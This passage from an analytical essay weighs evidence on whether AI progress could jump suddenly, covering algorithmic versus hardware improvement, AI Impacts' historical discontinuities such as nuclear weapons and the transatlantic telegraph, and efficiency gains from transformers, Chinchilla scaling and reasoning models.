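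Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, dealt with the selection problem by starting from textbooks. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem. They then calculated how fast 110 of these families had improved and compared those rates with the growth in chip performance between 1978 and 2017.

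| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

Even with a billion items, most families improved more slowly than hardware. The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items.

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families hardly improved at all, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In the second group, the early methods typically needed work that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. If the work doubles with every extra item, 100 items take about 10³⁰ steps. A method whose work grows with the cube of the number of items takes a million, and no foreseeable computer could have made up that difference.

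Among the families that barely improved, some have received little study, some remain intractable, and others already have the best possible algorithm. For example, sorting a list by comparing its items requires a minimum number of comparisons, and good methods already come close to that minimum. So even if information can change very fast, there are mathematical limits to how much some software can improve.

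Sherry and Thompson counted steps instead of timing programs. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and only improvements that change how the amount of work grows as the problem gets larger. This method leaves out much of the engineering that made CPLEX faster. It could also have exaggerated progress, because an algorithm can look good in theory but have so much fixed overhead that nobody uses it, as with some fast methods for multiplying matrices. They checked the algorithm families for which they could count the steps in more detail and found almost no exaggeration overall.

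### Training AI

Training a neural network has no exact answer, so researchers measure its efficiency by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much computation different methods need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a study from OpenAI, used as its baseline AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, training a network to the same accuracy took 44 times less computation.

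Anson Ho and colleagues extended this approach to language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

Whether AI software has improved faster than hardware depends on whether "hardware" means better chips or more computation. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the speed of the chips used for AI doubled about every 2.3 years, or grew 1.35-fold a year. AI software has clearly improved faster than that. But developers also bought many more chips and ran them for longer, and Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues found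 that this growth had contributed more to the progress of language models than better algorithms had.

New chips and data centres take time to build, so a singularity that happened within weeks would have to come almost entirely from better software running on existing machines. New hardware, which has so far contributed more to progress than software has, would add little.

Estimates published in December 2025 were higher. Epoch AI put results from many benchmarks, standard tests of AI ability, on a single scale. It found faster algorithmic progress than earlier work had, though its results were broadly consistent with that work. Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team studied models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. The ends of his range reflect different ways of averaging the same data.

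These estimates differ so widely partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after their main training. Scher used benchmark scores, which also reflect the additional training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. He measured catch-up progress, which is how much less computation a later model needs to match an earlier one. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the computation counted for the small model then leaves out the computation used for the large one. The computation counted for catching up can therefore fall very quickly without the best models improving at the same rate. Size may matter too, since Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale.

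The most relevant rate for the argument about a sudden singularity is how fast the best result from a *fixed* amount of computation improves. Scher's figure is a poor guide to this rate. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is closer, but its data end in 2023.

### The case that software is slow

Many computer users have the opposite impression, that new software is always slower than the old. The saying that "software gets slower, more rapidly than hardware gets faster" is known as Wirth's law, after the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth.

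Wirth's law is compatible with the solver measurements, because those hold the task fixed, while everyday programs take on new features and more elaborate graphics. Programmers also have little reason to save computing power when it is cheap. The law is still a problem for the claim that software improves faster *because* it is information, since a word processor is information just as much as CPLEX is. Solvers became faster because customers paid for speed and developers spent decades providing it.

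In a talk for programmers, Vinge (2005) returned to the outcome he had ranked second in 1998, in which people fail to manage the complexity of software. In this scenario, programs grow larger for less and less benefit, and huge projects fail. Research in physics and materials science then suffers, so hardware stops improving as well. Programmers must either dig through old code or reinvent what it did. But wasteful programs can still be very capable, and Vinge also expected software close to a singularity to waste far more computing power than the software of 2005.

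His logarithmic law, "Murphy's Counterpoint", resembles what Grace found in chess. A comparison of versions of one program, Rybka, suggested that doubling the number of processors adds roughly 30 to 60 Elo points. In earlier tests of another program, looking further ahead helped less once the program's rating passed about 2,000 points. But Grace noted that progress can look slow on one measure and fast on another. Doubling a program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines, but looking one level further ahead takes about six times the speed.

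In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a more direct case against a near singularity in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough because someone would also have to write the software, which they thought would require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected that understanding to become harder to extend as it deepened, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

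Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had predicted a singularity by 2045, replied that software was improving exponentially too. He cited an example from a 2010 report by scientific advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, computers had become about 43 million times faster at solving a production-planning problem. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

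That example is far from typical. Its algorithmic gain is 13 times Bixby's average for linear programming over nearly the same years, and Grace thought the mathematician who publicised it had very likely chosen it to show a large speed-up. Sherry and Thompson criticised the presidential report for drawing a broad conclusion from linear solvers alone.

Kurzweil's reply also missed part of Allen's argument. Allen doubted that people would soon know how to program human-level intelligence at all, whereas a faster solver does a job they already know how to program. The solver record gives Kurzweil some support, since Koch and colleagues write that when a mixed-integer problem goes from unsolvable to solved, the reason is almost always a better algorithm. But in those cases, people could already state the problem exactly and check a solution.

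Developments since 2011 have weakened Allen's claim about cognition. Engineers built today's language models by training large neural networks, without a detailed theory of how people think. They also used rapidly growing amounts of computation, so this success doesn't show that software improved faster than hardware.

### Where software won

Software has outpaced hardware most clearly on large problems whose early methods were far from the best possible, especially when somebody was willing to pay for improvements. Mixed-integer programming over the past two decades is probably an example, as is AI training if the comparison is with the speed of a single chip. In SAT solving, software and hardware have improved at about the same rate. Software has improved more slowly than hardware in linear programming since the early 2000s and on most textbook problems of moderate size. The claim that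 software has improved faster than hardware is therefore false in general. It is true of AI in a limited sense, because algorithms have improved faster than chips but more slowly than the total computation used in training has grown.

Even a fast average rate of improvement wouldn't show that progress comes in jumps, because a gain of about a thousandfold in ten years could come from one idea or from ten annual doublings. Progress was uneven in the textbook algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied. They averaged only 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm, and those improvements were often very large. Commercial solvers improved much more steadily, partly because their scores average over many problems and partly because each solver combines many techniques. A single breakthrough can transform a program that does one well-defined task, but it has less effect on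 a program that depends on hundreds of parts.

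## How often has technology made a sudden jump?

Algorithms have improved through a mixture of leaps and small steps. Other technologies have longer histories, so they give a better idea of how often a single development far surpasses everything before it. AI Impacts spent several years collecting such cases to help judge whether progress in AI is likely to be abrupt. It calls them discontinuities, meaning jumps above the earlier trend of some metric, and measures each jump by how many years it would have taken at the old rate of progress.

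### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from friends and from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and others from searching Google's images for graphs with abrupt bends. AI Impacts also offered rewards for strong examples, which Discover magazine put at between $50 and $500.

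For each candidate, the researchers then looked for something to measure. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, they might measure the pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day or the cost of cleaning it. They dropped many suggestions because they found no data. They ended up with 38 trends (37 by another of their counts) in about 21 areas.

At each data point, they asked what someone who knew only the earlier points would have expected. They normally assumed the old trend was either linear, adding the same amount every year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage every year. They calculated its average rate between the previous data point and an earlier one, not necessarily the first. If progress had clearly sped up, they could start a new trend, but they generally waited for two jumps in a row.

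Suppose the metric stood at m₀ at the last data point and reaches m₁ after a further Δt years. The size of the discontinuity, D, is then

- D = (m₁ − m₀)/s − Δt for a linear trend that adds s each year
- D = T × log₂(m₁/m₀) − Δt for an exponential trend that doubles every T years

Subtracting Δt removes the progress people would have expected in the meantime. So if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, D is zero.

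If a metric has doubled every ten years and now stands at 100, an invention that lifts it almost immediately to 800 delivers 30 years of progress, because an eightfold rise is three doublings. Someone who assumed the trend was linear would calculate a larger jump. The metric rose from 50 to 100 over the past ten years, or by five a year, and at that rate the extra 700 would take 140 years. If the same person measured from forty years back, when the metric stood at 6.25, the average gain would be only 2.3 a year and the jump would equal almost 300 years.

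The choice matters because AI Impacts calls a jump "moderate" if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and "large" if it equals more than 100 years. The jump in this example is moderate under one interpretation of past progress and large under the other two.

The researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. If the old data are sparse or noisy, a new point that misses the trend line is not very surprising. The robustness rating was one researcher's judgement, not the result of a statistical test.

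### Ten large jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events produced large, robust discontinuities.

| Year | Event | Metric | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
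| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | About 130 |
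| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five more events produced robust jumps of moderate size. One was the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which was 90 years ahead of the trend in building height. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of their best-guess trends, but those trends were too unclear for the jumps to be remarkable.

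Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and 20 (53%) had a jump of some kind. Large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, so most progress came in other ways, even though the researchers had found these trends by looking for jumps. Grace nevertheless wrote that large jumps were more common than she used to think.

She also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. This was a quick observation, and Grace warned that it needed checking. If the pattern holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress may follow. A singularity would require more than that, because each advance would have to speed up the next, and a trend can move from slow steady growth to fast steady growth without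 this happening.

Several famous inventions brought more gradual progress than their reputations suggest. Penicillin is the best example. AI Impacts looked for its effect on syphilis in the United States, but found no jump in cases or deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths did fall steeply, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin doesn't seem to have cured a much larger share of the patients who took it. Its great advantage was that it was far less unpleasant, so more patients completed their treatment. Treatment had also been improving rapidly before penicillin. Not long before, doctors still commonly used mercury, and they had only recently begun deliberately infecting patients with malaria as a treatment.

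The printing press didn't produce a robust jump either, but it had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the figures for earlier gins are too unreliable to confirm this.

The table can't show whether an idea caused each jump, how much people had to build first, or how soon it changed anyone's life. These factors matter more to the argument for a sudden singularity than the number of years, and they differ greatly from case to case.

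### Nuclear weapons

Early gunpowder was about half as powerful as the same mass of TNT. More than a thousand years later, in 1942, the best chemical explosive was nearly twice as powerful as TNT. In 1945, Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own mass of TNT. The change was even larger than this comparison suggests, because Fat Man's mass includes the whole bomb, not just the explosive.

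AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats earlier progress as exponential, which makes the jump to nuclear weapons equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. A linear trend from early gunpowder would make it nearly four million years. The jump is enormous on either trend, so the exact number matters little.

One idea was certainly essential. Physicists had recently discovered fission, in which a heavy atom splits and releases energy, and they realised that a chain of such splittings could make a bomb. The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. Until a few years before 1945, physicists generally didn't think such weapons possible, as AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes. Once they did, the United States tried to build them almost immediately, according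 to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*

The idea for an atomic bomb was useless without an industry to build it. The Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and 90% of that went on factories and producing the fissile material. Park (2023) writes in *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* that the project took three years to develop a bomb, which was first used in war only weeks after the first test.

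So the world changed within weeks of the first working device, but years after the idea. Building the factories took most of that time. Of the historical cases, this one best supports the argument for a sudden singularity, because a software breakthrough might not need new factories. If there is a compute overhang, data centres already hold the equivalent of the fissile material. The case would support the argument much less if a new AI method also needed three years of construction.

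The jump disappears if the metric is cost. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it replaced, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. Including the whole cost of the Manhattan Project raises the figure for the early bombs to about $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb, so the true gap may be smaller or may not exist. Still, they don't show a sudden drop in the cost of explosive power.

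In 1945, though, the explosive power one aircraft could carry mattered more than cost. Fat Man weighed about four and a half tons and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. Cost doesn't capture this, so it is a poor guide to how abruptly the world changed.

### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough. Physicists discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, which superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin, or about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next six decades they found materials that worked at higher temperatures, up to about 23 kelvin. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin.

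In 1986 researchers found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that superconducted at up to 35 kelvin. This shocked theorists, who hadn't expected it from such a material, but the temperature was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The large jump came the following year, when a related ceramic, YBCO, superconducted at up to 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts that jump at 140 years ahead of the trend.

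The record superconducting temperature had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, so the 58 kelvin between the two ceramics equals about 141 years of progress, minus the one year that had passed between them. If the record had instead been growing by a fixed percentage each year, YBCO would be only about 34 years ahead of the trend. This means one of the ten "large" jumps is large only because AI Impacts treated the old trend as linear. That was reasonable, since the early data look fairly straight, but nobody had a theory that required the trend to be linear.

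High-temperature superconductivity is the case that comes closest to a jump from a single insight. Looking among ceramics instead of metals was enough to find a whole family of superconductors, and nobody had to build an industry first. Progress also sped up afterwards, with the record temperature rising by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. But the surprising discovery of 1986 barely raised the record, and the big gain came later, when people searched similar materials.

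The practical effects were much smaller than the jump in the record. YBCO works in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin, so it doesn't need the far colder liquid helium. Yet the superconducting wires in hospital MRI scanners still sit in liquid helium, as Chemical Processing's *AI accelerates search for higher temperature superconductors* reports. Almost forty years after the discovery, *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7* (Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues, 2026) reports renewed interest in these ceramics for the next generation of magnets, and explains that defects in the material can badly weaken its superconductivity. Engineers also needed other properties from a superconductor, and the higher temperature didn't supply them.

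### The transatlantic telegraph

Until the first transatlantic telegraph cable was laid in 1858, messages from New York to London went by ship, and even the fastest ships took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump at 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate for a 140-character message, a length the researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily. An exponential trend fitted to the same steamship speeds would put it at about 200 years, which is still large.

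The first cable took more than 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria and failed completely after six weeks. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. There was no lasting connection until 1866.

Telegraphs had worked on land for years before 1858, so the first transatlantic cable did not come from a new insight. The difficulty was getting a cable across the ocean. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts, put in a lot of his own money and formed new companies when the old ones collapsed. Most of the eight-year gap between the two working cables seems to have come from a lack of support, though on the 1865 attempt the cable broke after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it, and the crew lost the end at the bottom of the sea.

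By contrast, the 1866 cable seems to have started carrying messages less than a day after the ship brought it to shore. Here, too, the sudden change came after long and expensive construction.

Whether telecommunications made a sudden jump also depends on the metric. The speed of a short message leapt, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of information that the best systems could carry multiplied by the distance. People who wanted a single urgent price from London could suddenly get it much faster, but a business that wanted to send whole ledgers would have seen steady improvement.

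### Jumps made of small steps

The telegraph record jumped because a cable didn't count until it was long enough to cross the Atlantic. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped for the same reason when aeroplanes replaced ships. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner a few years later. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, so the record reflected none of their first 16 years of progress until then. That year the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

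Missiles had an even stricter threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can reach another continent only if it is already going extremely fast when it starts to coast. A missile slow enough to fit the old trend would have fallen short. Grace points out that someone who followed both rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted this jump.

The same mechanism could operate in AI. A program might get steadily better at research for years before an ordinary improvement made it good enough to work alone. The number of discoveries by unassisted programs would then leap from zero, even though the underlying skills had improved only slightly. That fits the idea of a breakthrough as a spark much better than the idea of a single enormous insight. It also means that anyone measuring those skills would see warning signs.

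Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, suggests in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a major technology almost always has little practical value, that the technology improves very quickly afterwards, and that lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one. He hasn't tested these patterns rigorously, but the 1858 cable fits them well. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the first pattern. Korzekwa thinks this is because fissile material was so scarce and the project so urgent that the engineers had to solve the practical problems before testing anything.

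If software follows the usual pattern, the first program to use a great new idea will be disappointing, and the danger or benefit will come from its successors. The delay might be short, though, because trying another version of a program is far cheaper than laying another cable.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts picked its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so its 32% figure can't be taken as the share for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer estimate. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, reasoning that its editors hadn't written it with discontinuities in mind. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a sudden jump.

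He decided that 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24% of the list. He then assumed that about a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for a large and robust jump. That leaves four in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

The assumption of a third is a guess, but AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies, which allows a small check. Sempere rated seven of them as plausible cases of a big jump, and AI Impacts confirmed three of the eight. Eight cases are far too few to test the assumption reliably, and they were probably among the more promising ones on the list.

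Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to make their first big jump. Excluding printing, the average was 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Only about one in ten technologies does, so the chance for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year.

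AI Impacts also found an average of about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years, but the agreement is partly luck. Its average includes long stretches of ancient history with hardly any data, and most of its jumps came after 1800. A technology has about a 2% chance of a large jump within 20 years if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and about an 18% chance if it is 1%. Sempere guessed that AI's chance of ever having a large and robust jump was about 30%, three times his general figure, but admitted that he had not raised it in a principled way.

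Unlike AI Impacts' method, his covers technologies that are hard to graph and doesn't favour those with a reputation for jumping. But it rests on one person's quick impressions, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them. Wikipedia's editors may also remember dramatic inventions better than dull ones. A reasonable starting guess is that about 10% of technologies ever make a large jump, but that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

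### What the numbers leave out

AI Impacts acknowledges that its selection was biased and describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest, which creates a small bias in the other direction. It seems very unlikely that this comes close to offsetting the bias from paying people for examples.

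The choice of metric is a more serious difficulty. With enough effort, people can find a metric that makes almost any invention look gradual, as with the cost of explosives, or one that makes it look sudden. AI Impacts excluded metrics obviously constructed to contain a jump, but it had no formal procedure for choosing among the sensible ones. The best defence is to decide which metric matters before looking at the graph. For a sudden singularity, that metric would be something like how much useful research a fixed amount of hardware can do, and no historical trend in the study resembles it.

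Many of the jumps were also in things that few people were trying to improve. The Paris Gun threw shells about 26 miles into the air, roughly two and a half times the previous record, but its payload was small and it was accurate enough only to hit a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Someone could perhaps have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. The *Great Eastern* was several times larger than any earlier ship, and it lost money for years because it never had enough passengers or cargo. Nobody seems to have built a larger ship for forty years. After the Egyptian pyramids, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years.

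Grace separated features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from all other metrics. The product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, including the less robust ones, while the other metrics averaged 0.7. A likely reason is that when people care about a result, they search hard for improvements and find many small ones before a large gap can open up. Developers care about the performance of AI and spend enormous sums on it, which makes a large unnoticed gap less likely than in a neglected field.

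Nuclear weapons show the limits of that argument, because armies had cared about explosives for centuries and still missed a gain of more than two-thousandfold. They couldn't have found it by searching harder among chemicals. Nobody can rule out that intelligence similarly has a source of ability that refining present methods would never reveal. The history of technology suggests only that such discoveries are rare.

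The study includes very little software. Its two AI trends were the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. But a ten-year jump is a demanding standard in a field where, by some estimates, the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, ten years of progress would be about a 30,000-fold gain. A new method that cut the cost of training an AI model to a hundredth would change the industry, yet it would count as a jump of less than five years under AI Impacts' method.

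## Have single ideas in AI produced sudden jumps?

Since 2012, four ideas in AI have looked most like sudden jumps: the deep convolutional network, the transformer, a better rule for allocating training compute, and the training methods behind "reasoning" models.

The first of these was the design of AlexNet, a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small, trainable pattern detectors across a whole image, and each further layer combines the patterns from the layer before. AlexNet won the 2012 contest with an error rate of about 15%, about two-fifths lower than the runner-up's rate of about 26%. An error meant that the right label was not among a program's five guesses for a test image.

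However, convolutional networks dated from the 1980s. AlexNet's designers trained a deep one on more than a million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips of the kind sold for video games. *AI Generations* (2025) argues that the start of deep learning depended on algorithmic work from the preceding decades. AlexNet is therefore weak evidence that a new insight can cause a jump, and better evidence for a compute overhang, because the chips were already on sale when its designers wrote a program that used them well.

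The transformer, introduced in 2017, was more original. Most language models had been LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Researchers at Google built a network around attention, a calculation that relates the words in a passage directly to one another. Others had already added attention to older networks, but the Google group showed that it could replace the word-by-word processing in those networks. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, so it suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

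The 2022 idea changed the balance between model size and training text, without requiring a new network. With a fixed amount of computation, developers can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised putting most of any extra computation into size. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

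### What the transformer was worth

Ho and colleagues' estimate of average progress in language models implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular ideas.

They began with ablations, replacing one part of a modern system with an older version and measuring how much more computation the system needed to reach the same result. Using a small transformer, they tested five kinds of component, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the method of representing each word's position. Most of the newer versions improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

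The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the step from an LSTM to a transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the complete modern system was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Generous estimates from other research for better data, better ways of dividing text into units, and networks that use only some of their parts for each word raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

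Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017 training runs. At the scale of 2023 runs, even a transformer without the later refinements would have been 352 times as efficient.

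A little algebra explains the growth. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−α) for the LSTM and C^(−β) for the transformer, where C is the amount of training computation and β is larger than α. The transformer's advantage then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β were equal, the exponent would be zero and the advantage would be the same at every scale. The researchers found roughly this when they compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the main refinements made after 2017.

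The Chinchilla rule also makes little difference to small models, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023. This assumes that developers had previously followed the 2020 advice, and nobody knows how many did. Together, the improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute another factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold.

Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms. On that basis, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, or 88% together with Chinchilla.

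These shares depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only about 29 million weights, while the 2023 figure is for training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The two ideas still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25%. But few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might bring their performance closer to that of transformers. Ho and colleagues' figure is also 6.5 times the total here, and the difference could come from better data, many smaller ideas or errors in either estimate.

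### Why small hardware can hide a large idea

Someone who compared the two networks only on a small computer would have seen a useful improvement but had little reason to expect a 352-fold one. A different idea might even make a small model worse and a large one much better. Small experiments can easily mislead people. The 2020 advice on model size was wrong partly because the experiments behind it used small models.

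A lone programmer who had the right idea might discard it, because only a large training run would show how good it was. This makes it harder for one person's insight to change everything overnight. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period.

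Scale-dependent ideas also make it harder to measure how fast software is improving. Suppose developers keep training the same transformer design while their computation grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. The design's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an earlier transformer of the same kind. Some of the measured progress in software may therefore come from buying more hardware rather than from new ideas.

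*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that, in an extreme version of scale-dependent progress, better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough computation to exploit them. After that, even a huge improvement in the algorithms cannot raise ability until there is more hardware.

But this limit was much tighter in 2017 than it is now. The transformer's advantage took years to grow because nobody in 2017 was training models at the scale of 2023. If someone found an equally good successor today, developers could immediately try it on far larger clusters, and more of the gain would arrive in the first big run. So the next such idea could probably cause a more abrupt jump than the transformer did, if somebody is willing to risk an expensive run on it.

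### Converting gains into years

If efficiency triples every year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' average, a G-fold gain equals log G ÷ log 3 years of progress. An idea that raises efficiency tenfold then equals about 2.1 years of progress, and one that raises it a thousandfold equals about 6.3 years.

| Idea | Estimated gain in efficiency | Years of progress at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
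| Transformer, at the scale of 2017 | 77-fold | 4.0 |
| Transformer, at the scale of 2023 | 352-fold | 5.3 |
| Chinchilla scaling, at the scale of 2023 | 3.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training of reasoning models | About 10-fold | 2.1 |

By this measure, none of the ideas comes close to the 100 years that AI Impacts requires for a large jump, but no idea could reach that threshold when it is applied directly to AI. Tripling every year for 100 years is a gain of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the training run in the earlier example used only 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Even a method that produced the same model in a single operation would be just 53 years ahead of the trend.

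How large the jump looks also depends on the trend it is compared with. The tripling rate is an average that already includes the transformer, so using it to judge the transformer makes the jump look smaller. The improvements that work at any scale amounted to 2.6-fold in eleven years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, even the 77-fold gain would equal about 50 years of progress, compared with four years at the tripling rate. This comparison is rough, because most of those smaller improvements came after the transformer.

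### Was o1 a jump or a change of pace?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers knew that this helped before OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 better at it. The model attempted many problems, and training adjusted its weights to make successful approaches more likely.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from reasoning models in terms of training computation. The researchers used earlier OpenAI models to work out how test scores rise with training computation. They then calculated how much more computation GPT-4o, the probable basis for o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Other tests and models gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate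 of about ten.

Some of that gain came from the extra computation that reasoning models use each time they answer. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used its extended reasoning, it produced 10 to 20 times as much text, and this seems to have contributed about as much as the new training did. The gain also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little gain in personal writing.

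The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how this affected the best models overall. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the leading model in June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0. Less than three months later, o1-preview scored 135.8 and the smaller o1-mini scored 136.6.

The record had risen by about 3.0 points a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. At that rate, o1-preview's 5.8-point rise would have taken 1.9 years. Only 0.2 years had passed, so o1-preview was 1.7 years ahead of the trend. The same calculation puts o1-mini 2.0 years ahead.

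That calculation probably exaggerates the jump. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that GPT-4 was unusually good for its time, so starting from it makes the following year look slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* goes back to December 2021 and finds that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, o1-preview was only half a year ahead. The early scores are very uncertain, as is o1-preview's, which has a 90% interval of 132.2 to 139.3. A reasonable estimate is that o1 was six months to two years ahead of its time.

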